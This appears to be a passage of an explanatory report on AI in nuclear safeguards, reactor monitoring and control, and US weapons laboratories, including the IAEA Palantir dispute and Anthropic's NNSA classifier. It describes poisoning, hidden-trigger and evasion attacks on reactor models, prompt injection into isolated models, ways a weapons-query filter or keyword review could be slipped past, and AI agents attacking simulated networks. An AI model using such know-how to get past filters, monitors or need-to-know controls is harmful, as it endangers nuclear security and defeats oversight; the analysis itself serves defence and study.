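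A more ambitious forger would add a news article and some social media posts about the laboratory. A model that summarised them all might report "several sources", even though they all came from the same office. Someone has to trace each source back to its origin. Participants in the agency's workshop saw a use for knowledge graphs in this work. These graphs store people, places and documents as linked points and help analysts check large amounts of text. A graph could show that every source led back to the same paper, if someone had recorded the links correctly.

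### The dispute over Palantir and Mosaic

In 2025 critics accused the IAEA of letting software decide whether Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Director General Rafael Grossi reported on Iran to the agency's Board of Governors on 31 May. On 12 June the board passed a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

On 24 June the Ron Paul Institute published *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025), an essay by the commentator Alastair Crooke that traced the resolution to an algorithm. The essay quotes the outlet DD Geopolitics as saying that the IAEA had relied since 2015 on "Palantir's Mosaic platform", a $50 million AI system that infers hostile intent from indirect signs. Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose early backers included the CIA. Mosaic had supposedly shaped the May report by flagging anomalies at Iranian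 sites.

The claim spread beyond partisan outlets. Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the IAEA, wrote in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that the agency had hired Palantir for a project called MOSAIC and that the company had "apparently" played a role in the report. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (March 2026) repeated a version of the claim.

Its best evidence is the 2018 Bloomberg article. Citing IAEA documents, Bloomberg reported that Palantir's tool was at the "analytical core" of the new Mosaic platform, where it turned databases into maps of the links between people, places and material. According to the article, the software could process some 400 million "digital objects" from around the world and helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled visits. Inspectors had made 60 such visits in Iran since 2016. Palantir declined to comment.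 An IAEA spokesman did not deny the report, and said that the data-mining programme ran in a secure environment and within the existing legal framework.

But Mosaic, short for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology, is not a Palantir product. It was a three-year overhaul of the agency's computers. The IAEA put its cost at €41 million, about $50 million at the time, and wrote that 150 in-house professionals had developed more than 20 applications. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) describes custom-built applications replacing a 20-year-old mainframe system. The $50 million attributed to an "AI system" therefore covered the whole project, including the software that inspectors use to plan trips and file reports. Bloomberg's figure of 60 unscheduled visits also changed in the retelling, to more than 60 Iranian sites under suspicion.

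The dates also count against the strongest versions of the claim. Byline Times reports that Mosaic flagged a surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June, too late to have influenced the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May. That report criticised Iran for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency linked these sites to a nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and it had been asking Iran about such matters since 2019. According to UN Geneva (2025), the IAEA's reports on Iran are based on inspections, monitoring equipment, environmental samples and satellite images.

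Grossi answered the accusation at the United Nations in October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of the press conference, quotes him rejecting the idea that the agency blindly followed "some mysterious AI platform". He said that AI helped to filter and order scientific publications and other open information, but that inspectors drew the conclusions. In the UN's own record, UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), he "vigorously" rejects the suggestion that an IAEA report led to war and says the report contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier ones.

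The evidence favours Grossi on the main point, since no one has produced a finding in the May report that rested on an algorithm's inference. Palantir's software may still have helped the agency decide what to examine. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* traces the agency's questions to an evaluation of all safeguards-relevant information in 2018 and 2019, soon after Bloomberg reported that the software was in use. Even if inspectors draw every conclusion themselves, they can depend on a program to choose which documents they see. Grossi's reported answer doesn't address how much the software influenced that choice, or whether the agency still uses it.

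### Accounting for a finding

The agency cannot settle such a dispute by publishing its files, because they contain confidential information from states. It could still keep a record that would convince an independent reviewer bound to secrecy. For each finding, the record would list the original sources, the version of any model that ranked or extracted them, analysts' corrections, and the people who approved the result.

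With that record, a reviewer could set aside everything the software had selected and check whether the remaining evidence still supported the finding. Uranium particles in a sample would still support it, though the reviewer would also want to know why inspectors had gone to that building. If the remaining evidence didn't support the finding, it would need a second look, even if it later proved correct. The reviewer should also read a random selection of documents that the model ranked low, because analysts may never have seen them and the record covers only what analysts used.

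The record would be just as useful if an accusation turned out to be right. If the agency discovered that a paper was forged, it could use the record to find and correct every summary, map and evaluation that had drawn on it. Without the record, the agency might delete the paper but keep relying on conclusions drawn from it.

The agency can lose access even over a false accusation, because inspectors depend on states to let them in. Governments were uneasy about its new methods years before the war. In 2018 the Russian envoy Vladimir Yermakov argued that the agency's growing powers were justified only if safeguards stayed objective, depoliticised and technically credible, and a group of non-aligned countries that included Brazil and India warned that the agency's integrity was at stake. A government that wants to keep inspectors out can use the story of a secret algorithm as a pretext, even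 if it doesn't believe the story. Other governments can more easily reject that pretext if someone they trust has traced the finding back to its evidence.

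## Machine learning in reactor monitoring and control

AI systems that answer questions about documents leave every action at a plant to a person. Others check readings from the reactor's instruments for signs of trouble, and a few experimental ones move its control rods, which lower its power by absorbing neutrons.

### From advice to control

AI assistants that advise reactor operators, such as NIVA, are already commercial products. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to the simulators that train operators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*.

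Anomaly detection software learns a plant's normal readings and flags departures from them. Utilities already use it to catch wear in pumps and turbines, and nuclear regulators have examined real-time monitoring in an OECD exercise. Using it to recognise a cyberattack on a reactor is still at the research stage. Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, tested this on a working reactor and estimated that widespread deployment was years away.

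AI control of reactors is also still at the research stage, although it has recently moved beyond simulators. In a demonstration reported in July 2026, a team in Idaho Falls adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, by sending commands to an auxiliary control rod through a cloud connection. According to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026), the team first used an automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls the demonstration a first for the United States. More such work is coming through Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the US Department of Energy, which includes automating reactor control at national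 laboratories (Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

Much of the interest comes from small reactors that companies hope to build in remote places. In Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, the engineer Stylianos Chatzidakis imagines staff monitoring several of them from a control room hundreds or thousands of miles away. Trey Lauderdale, whose company built NIVA, expects people to stay involved in running plants for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

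### Cyberattacks on a live reactor

PUR-1 dates from 1962 and switched to digital controls in 2019. In 2025 it was the only facility with an NRC licence for a fully digital safety and control system, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue’s research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025).

With NRC funding, Dahm and colleagues studied what happens if a malfunction or an attack keeps a reactor running after an operator presses the shutdown button. An attacker might also send false readings to the operator's screens so that the shutdown seems to have worked, or flood the network with traffic until the screens stop responding. The team staged eight such events and combined them into one normal state and 13 abnormal ones.

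Attacks and malfunctions can look alike. At the Davis-Besse plant in 2003, a computer worm overloaded the network and made a safety display unavailable for five hours. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 2006, faulty equipment overloaded the network, and operators shut the reactor down by hand.

The normal data came from the real reactor and covered 67 signals from the plant, such as neutron counts, and 11 from its computer network, recorded between August 2022 and June 2023. The network flooding was also real, and raised traffic from about 30 packets a second to as many as 24,000. The team only simulated a disabled shutdown system. It edited recordings to look as if someone had pressed the shutdown button without effect, then pasted in readings from successful shutdowns to imitate an attacker's false data.

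Dahm and colleagues compared five kinds of model and chose the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the data. One forest labelled each 20-second window of reactor readings as normal or abnormal, and another checked the network for flooding. When the readings were abnormal, a third forest classified the cause as false data or something else.

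On data like those in its training set, the system caught 1,246 of 1,252 abnormal windows, raised no false alarms in 37,560 normal ones, and made no mistakes about flooding or false data. The team then falsified two instrument channels that it had left unaltered in the training data. The flood detector still worked, but the abnormality detector missed 361 of 1,540 windows, or 23%. The forest used to detect false data labelled all 7,522 of its windows as attacks, although only 1,541 were. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 34%.

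Dahm and colleagues call the first two stages robust in this harder test. That description is fair for the flood detector but too favorable for the monitor, which missed nearly a quarter of the abnormal windows.

The near-perfect scores may also overstate the system's performance. The 20-second windows started one second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 19 seconds of data. If the team divided them at random between training and testing, most test windows would nearly duplicate a training window. The edited recordings may also contain regular patterns that a real attack would lack.

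The experiment assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the AI or the reactor's physical sensors. The team excluded the sensors because most are analogue and no publicly known attack has started there. Because the team also excluded attacks on the AI, the results do not show how the monitor would perform against someone who knew it was there.

### Idaho's six attack scenarios

*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, considers attacks on the models in a largely autonomous reactor. The reactor's software would classify events, such as the failure of a coolant pump, and use the result to choose a response, such as shutting down. An attacker who corrupted the classification could change the response without sending the reactor any commands.

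| Attack | Target in the scenario | What success would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A model running on a reprogrammable chip | The model gives wrong answers |
| Hidden trigger, or Trojan | A model that classifies plant events | The model works normally until a chosen signal appears |
| Backdoor | The computers used to train models | The attacker keeps a way back in |
| Evasion | An access-control system with several checks | The system admits someone it should refuse |
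| Inference | A plant's model, attacked by an insider | The insider learns how the model behaves and can copy it |
| Reprogramming | Video surveillance of nuclear material | The model performs a task of the attacker's choosing |

The table lists six scenarios, and nobody carried out all of them against a nuclear facility. Teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University each demonstrated an attack in the laboratory, using plant simulators and a hardware test bed. The results included models that misclassified sudden changes in a plant. The report's research chapters cover model copying, hidden triggers, evasion and mislabelled training data, but none covers video surveillance, so that scenario seems not to have been tested.

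A follow-up study, *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023), tried similar attacks on simulator data and on standard image datasets, such as handwritten digits and clothes. The attacks included altering inputs, the method that fooled Sandia's classifier of uranium cylinders. The simulator results are more relevant to a reactor than the image results, but neither came from a working plant.

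Copying a model turned out to be very feasible because automated tools require little knowledge of machine learning or the original data, and few defences exist. An attacker can practise on the copy, though making it does not directly harm a plant. Spirito and colleagues therefore recommend treating training data as highly sensitive.

Hidden triggers looked easier to counter. Retraining could remove them, and early results showed statistical differences between the internal numbers of infected and clean models. Spirito and colleagues advise developers to retrain continuously before putting a model into use. But each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, so the advice helps only if the developer controls where new data come from.

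### A language model that proposes rod movements

*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to control a simulated reactor. The model has 360 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and trained in six hours on one consumer graphics card. It receives the reactor's current power and a target power, and returns a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups, or banks, of control rods. A simulator of a pressurised water reactor, the most common commercial type, carries out the command and calculates the final power.

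The team first trained the model on valid rod commands alone, so that it learned their format and limits, and then on commands paired with power changes. A version that skipped the first stage succeeded 0.3% of the time. More training data helped greatly, as 2,000 test runs at each size showed:

| Training scenarios | Final power within 5% of target | Within 1% | Runs off by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
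| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0 |

A simple formula with separate settings for six kinds of power change reached 75.8% within the 5% band. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that better conventional controllers exist, but they have not yet compared their model with those controllers.

The best model missed its power target by more than 5% in 53 runs. Almost all of these misses happened when it moved both banks at once, which worked in only 23 of 75 attempts. At the same failure rate, a plant that changed power twice a day would miss its target by more than 5% about once every 19 days.

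In the main test, the rods always started from the same positions. The team also trained a version to handle a second arrangement, with the two banks' starting positions swapped. From the swapped positions, 90.3% of runs ended within 5% of the target, and the worst was off by 21.2%. The main test therefore had no errors above 10% partly because of where the rods started.

The model is still far from a controller that a regulator could license. It issues one command and receives no readings while the rods move, whereas a working controller measures the power and keeps correcting it. The test also scored only the final power, so a run could overshoot the target before settling and still count as a success. Lee and colleagues did not test faulty sensors, worn equipment or hostile inputs. They present the model as a candidate component within a larger system of checks, and say their results do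 not establish that it is safe to deploy. The 2026 demonstration on PUR-1 used a real reactor, but it involved a different kind of model, which made small adjustments through one auxiliary rod.

### What limits the damage from a wrong model

If an AI controller ordered a large, unwanted rise in reactor power, the power could not jump straight to the level ordered, because the control rods move only as fast as their motors drive them. In a pressurised water reactor operating normally, the chain reaction also slows as the fuel and water heat up, which helps limit the rise.

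A separate protection system works independently of the controller, comparing readings from its own sensors with limits engineers set in advance. In the 2026 demonstration, according to an Idaho National Laboratory statement, "the reactor’s own safety controls always have the final say". If a reading crosses a limit, whether because of a hijacked model or a broken pump, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods, and the rods drop into the core. An operator can do the same with a button. At PUR-1 the rods are fully in within a second.

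Network design is another barrier to AI control. As Dahm and colleagues explain, NRC guidance recommends one-way outbound links for a plant's most protected networks, so an AI monitor outside them can read the reactor's data but cannot send commands back. A controller has to send commands, so it requires much stronger evidence than a monitor. Sending commands through the cloud, as the PUR-1 team did, would be hard to reconcile with that guidance at a power plant if the commands had to enter one of those networks.

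These barriers have to stay independent of the AI to contain its mistakes. If the controller and the protection system share a sensor, one false reading could cause errors in both. If staff use an AI assistant to decide when to recalibrate the protection system's instruments, bad advice could leave that system less able to catch the controller's errors. Remote operation also weakens manual shutdown, because a remote operator needs a working network connection to shut down the reactor.

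### False reassurance and needless shutdowns

The fuel in a power reactor keeps producing heat after the control rods are inserted, and it remains dangerous unless operators keep it cool. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a control-room light led operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed. They misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. An AI monitor that wrongly reported normal conditions could mislead operators in the same way, especially if they had learned to trust it over their instruments.

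In the Purdue scenario, the AI receives the same data as the operator's screens. If an attacker falsifies those data well enough, the screens and the AI will both indicate that the reactor has shut down when it hasn't. This agreement might convince an operator who would otherwise have doubted the screens. A direct reading from an instrument the attacker can't reach would probably help more than a better AI model.

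False alarms can cause harm too. In 2008 a maintenance update disrupted computers at the Hatch plant in Georgia and the reactor shut down, although no attack or AI was involved. A needless shutdown is usually safe, but it strains equipment and loses revenue. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth $1.2 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. If many plants used the same monitor, a faulty update could shut down several at once and leave the grid short of power.

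The Purdue monitor raised no false alarms in 37,560 windows, but at one window per second that is only about ten hours of operation. Even if the windows were independent, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about seven false alarms a day. Operators who received that many would soon start to ignore them, and an attacker could deliberately trigger a few before the real attack.

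If a machine-learning monitor could shut down a reactor by itself, anyone who could fool the monitor could cause a shutdown. Letting it block a shutdown would be far worse. It would do less harm as an extra alarm that prompts an operator to check independent instruments. The check might take several minutes, but the protection system would still act on its own if a reading crossed a limit in the meantime.

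## Language models at US nuclear weapons laboratories, and a filter for weapons questions

The United States develops its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons stockpile. Staff at all three use large language models, one of which runs on a classified supercomputer with no connection to the internet. The NNSA has also helped Anthropic build a filter meant to identify people seeking help with nuclear weapons from its chatbot, Claude.

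### From office chatbots to a classified supercomputer

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three laboratories share. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes OpenAI's representatives arriving that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August Venado was on a classified network and running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

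The laboratory said the work included studies of how plutonium ages and of protection against biological threats. Venado also simulates how weapons behave under stress, which matters because the United States has not tested one since 1992. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

Vox may be overstating when it writes that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive weapons data. Grider also showed Vox's reporter a library of magnetic tapes holding data too sensitive for any accessible network. The laboratory's announcement doesn't say which files the model can search on its own, so the model may see only what a scientist gives it.

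Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a staff chatbot that runs on a separate copy of ChatGPT in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's cloud, set up so that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or answers.

Livermore expanded its use of Claude in July 2025. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that the model was available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that a week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department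 of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. It is unclear what happened to Livermore's access after that. A laboratory that relies on a hosted model can lose it overnight for reasons unrelated to security, but a copy on the laboratory's own machine keeps running until someone there switches it off.

Classified AI work is spreading beyond Venado. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, run with Amazon, that connects its laboratories and weapons plants. The service is the first with agency-wide permission to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes weapons design information, and it will host AI projects. Los Alamos is also preparing a supercomputer called Mission, which will run "frontier-scale AI models" alongside weapons simulations, according to a newsletter from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). The first part should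 arrive in late 2026 and the rest in 2027 and 2028.

The new machines are meant for AI agents as well as chatbots. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported that nearly 100 of its people joined colleagues from other sites in July for a practical class on agents. According to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026), Darío Gil, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, said agents were already in use across the department's laboratories. Many of those laboratories do no weapons work, so his statement does not show that agents run on classified networks.

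### What isolation protects

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's controls. To steal the copy on Venado, a thief has to get into a guarded building or recruit someone who works there. But once OpenAI delivered the briefcases, there was one more copy to protect, and OpenAI relies on Los Alamos to guard it.

Isolating a model also protects the questions that staff ask it. A month of queries about how one alloy corrodes could show which part of a weapon worries its designers, even if no single query contained a secret. On Venado, these queries stay inside the laboratory's network. Sandia's chatbot runs in a data centre that another company operates, and settings and contracts keep the queries from Microsoft and OpenAI. This is weaker protection than Venado's isolation.

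A closed network mainly protects the files from theft. A planted instruction could still hijack a model on the network, as an email hijacked Copilot in EchoLeak, but the model would have no outside server to send the stolen text to.

### What gets past it

Everyone with a login to a classified network has passed a background check, but weapons secrecy also depends on "need to know", which means that a person cleared for one subject isn't entitled to read about others. A model that searches more files than its user may open would bypass that rule. A model could also help a disloyal employee, who could ask for a one-page summary instead of copying thousands of files and attracting attention. The laboratory can counter this by logging questions, which makes it easy to notice when a plutonium chemist suddenly asks about detonators.

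The laboratories also depend on suppliers. Los Alamos can check that a file of weights is the same one OpenAI sent, but nobody can tell by reading the weights whether someone planted a hidden trigger during training, the kind of attack that Idaho National Laboratory studied for reactors. A closed network would keep such a trigger from sending data out, but the model could still give a slightly wrong answer when the trigger appeared. Someone also has to carry each update into a closed network, so a laboratory may be left with an older model that is less resistant to planted instructions.

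An isolated model makes as many mistakes as a connected one, and weapons designers cannot test its suggestions by exploding a bomb. They have to compare them with simulations and with records of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out before 1992. The simulations are an independent check only if the same model did not help write them. Grider told Vox, "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business." If the laboratories hand programming over to AI, they will need another way to catch an error that appears in both the suggestion and the simulation.

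People also regularly move data across the gap, bringing in scientific papers and software and taking out results for publication. Software that scans incoming files for malware would probably let through a paper containing an English sentence addressed to a language model. In an outgoing summary, a model might rephrase a classified fact in words that a search for forbidden keywords would miss. A human reviewer would then have to recognise the fact in unfamiliar wording.

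### Sharing a model without sharing the files

Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes Chandler, a prototype language model that the three laboratories trained together without pooling their data. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said commercial models "often fall short" on the agency's questions because they have not been trained on its specialised data.

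Chandler's developers used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own files. After each round, the laboratories exchange the updated weights, software averages them into a single model, and every laboratory starts the next round from that model. If training at Sandia raises one weight by 0.3 and training at the other two laboratories leaves it unchanged, a simple average raises it by 0.1.

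An intruder who poisoned the training files at one laboratory would also change the model at all three, though the other two would dilute the effect in each round. The exchanged weights could also reveal passages the model has memorised. The laboratories signed an agreement on how to handle and transfer the weights, but how to keep the model from memorising or reproducing the data is a subject for further research, according to Sandia Lab News. Until they solve this problem, it would be prudent to protect the finished model as strictly as the most sensitive file used to train it.

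CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that national laboratories hold decades of scientific data, much of it raw or unstructured. That disorder offers a little protection, because a thief has to work out what the data contains. Once the data is cleaned, labelled and made searchable for AI, it is more useful to spies as well as scientists.

### The SharePoint intrusion

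In July 2025 intruders broke into the NNSA's network through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. They exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that attackers use before the maker has a fix. Microsoft found that three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint since at least 7 July, according to Salem (2025), *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*. The attacks reached the Department of Energy on 18 July, and the NNSA was one of hundreds of victims. The headline attributes the NNSA breach to Chinese hackers, but Microsoft's statement, as Salem reports it, links the three groups to the wider campaign and not specifically to the NNSA break-in. Microsoft was still investigating other attackers.

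The known damage was small. The department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The department said in a statement that the breach affected "a very small number of systems", according to beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*. The assurance about secrets is weaker because it comes from an unnamed person, who told Bloomberg that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised (Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025). Bloomberg also published this only five days after the attack reached the department, when investigators had very probably not finished their work.

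No public account of this intrusion mentions an AI system. The intrusion matters for AI because office assistants often draw on document stores like SharePoint, so an intruder who could edit one could poison what the assistant retrieves. Testing the model alone would not find this weakness.

The case also complicates the argument for keeping systems on site. Quartz reports that the flaw affected only organisations running SharePoint on their own servers, and the department credited its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud with limiting the damage. Venado is less exposed than those servers because outsiders can't send it requests.

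### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

Questions about nuclear weapons are part of the job at Los Alamos National Laboratory. When a member of the public asks Claude about such weapons, Anthropic has to decide whether the person is a student, a journalist or someone trying to build a bomb, and much of the knowledge needed to tell them apart is classified.

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for weapons work (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). After a year of tests, the agency drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It classified the list at a level that let Anthropic read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign,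 and announced the classifier in August 2025.

The NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results. NNSA experts checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The experts could correct a label without explaining the classified information behind the correction.

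In the published test, the classifier labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic took this to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The test was too small to show that the classifier's false-alarm rate is very low. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. If it was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts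 with no false alarms.

The classifier raised some false alarms once it was running on real conversations. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the testers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful adversary would avoid. Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rates for live traffic.

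It also says only that the classifier monitors "a percentage" of conversations. If that were 10%, the system would catch at most about 10% of dangerous conversations, even if its labels were perfectly accurate.

Little is known about what has changed since. Anthropic planned to share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, so that competitors could build similar filters. The government's March 2026 review of its dealings with Anthropic would have covered the NNSA partnership. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would have no comparable way to learn when a new kind of question becomes worrying.

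### Ten conversations in ten million

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Nobody has published the real figures, but suppose that 10 of every 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 9.5 dangerous ones on average and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged conversations would be dangerous.

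The false-alarm rate has far more influence on this result than the detection rate does:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the most the published test allows) | 9.5 | 370,000 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.0001% | 9.5 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add half a true alarm and leave the false ones as they were.

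A second check greatly reduces the time people spend on review. At five minutes each, people would need more than 800 hours to review 10,000 flagged conversations. If an automatic second stage, such as Anthropic's summaries, dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and nine true ones would remain, and one person could review them in a little over nine hours. The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both classify a gradual, well-disguised conversation as coursework, the second stage doesn't help catch it.

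The number of false alarms a company can accept also depends on how it responds to an alarm. Sending a conversation to another automatic check doesn't affect the user. Refusing to answer annoys some students. Under these assumptions, closing accounts or calling the police based on the first alarm alone would wrong about 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous person identified.

### Help with attacking a nuclear site

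Someone might also ask a model for help attacking an existing nuclear facility. Lackner and Kara (2025) examined this for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They start from the view, common among specialists, that a terrorist group's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, not learning how a crude bomb works. They therefore concentrate on theft of the most dangerous category of material, which for plutonium begins at two kilograms, and on sabotage that releases enough radiation to harm people outside the site. They did not study attacks on the AI systems a facility uses.

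Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning, and carrying it out. The experts they consulted generally expected AI to help most with the first two. Licence applications, environmental reviews and court cases make a lot of information about nuclear sites public. Most people could not draw useful conclusions from so much technical material, but a model might combine the documents, compare sites of the same design, or guess at redacted text. In planning, it might analyse past attacks or write convincing messages to employees. During the attack, it could also write code for a cyberattack, but someone would probably still have to physically enter the best-protected sites.

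Lackner and Kara's evidence is expert opinion, gathered in two online meetings, in July and October 2025, and in a number of consultations with specialists in AI and nuclear security. They report no experiment in which anyone used a model to plan anything, and they do not say how many experts took part. The study is a reasonable list of risks, but it can't show how likely any of them is. Models have become much better at breaking into computer networks since late 2025, so the study's cautious view of the third phase may be out of date.

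The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, funded the workshops. The study concludes that responsibility for reducing the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. That conclusion serves the funder's interests, but the argument for it is sound. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards against misuse, so a power plant can't count on every model refusing to help.

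Even on Claude, Anthropic's classifier would probably do little to stop requests for information about a nuclear plant's backup power. The NNSA's list separates weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, and these questions fall in the second category. Engineers, regulators and local campaigners ask them for good reasons, and far more often than saboteurs do, so a filter for them would have a worse base-rate problem than the weapons classifier has.

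### Whether the help adds anything

Sceptics argue that a chatbot can add little to what is already public. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which condenses a WIRED article, calls building nuclear weapons "a solved problem" and points out that the original science is 80 years old. North Korea developed nuclear weapons without a chatbot's help. Lackner and Kara partly agree with the sceptics, since they think a group that had the nuclear material might be able to build a crude device from published information. Some of their experts also noted that software could sift large amounts of data long before the latest models.

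The reply is that public information can still be hard to use. North Korea had a state's money, reactors and scientists. A group of six people has none of these, and it lacks the expertise to know which of a million pages matter and the time to read them. A model could provide some of that expertise and save some of that time, much as one saves Diablo Canyon's staff hours of searching.

The two sides disagree about how much a language model would help an attacker, which an experiment could estimate. Researchers could ask two similar groups of people to plan an attack on a fictional facility, one with a current model and the other with only a search engine, and have security experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. Neither the Vienna study nor Anthropic's announcement reports such a trial. The NNSA may have learned something comparable from its tests of Claude, but it has good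 reason to keep those results secret.

For now, the sceptics' point about material is more useful to a facility. Guards, barriers and locked vaults work even against a well-informed thief. Lackner and Kara also suggest that governments reconsider how much they publish about nuclear sites. Publishing less might help with new documents, though it would somewhat reduce public scrutiny of the industry. It would do little about old documents, which anyone could already have copied, as Atomic Canyon did with the NRC's public records.

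## AI agents in simulated and real break-ins

The experts whom Lackner and Kara consulted in 2025 expected AI to help attackers mainly with choosing a target and planning. By the end of 2026, AI agents could take over a simulated company network on their own, and an unknown attacker had used a model to look for industrial equipment inside a real water utility. Small utilities have long had some protection because skilled intruders are scarce and usually have better targets. Agents weaken that protection by doing work that used to require a skilled intruder.

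### From an office network to a cooling tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan an attack, move from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. It has only seven steps, but they span both IT and operational technology, so a model needs skills in each.

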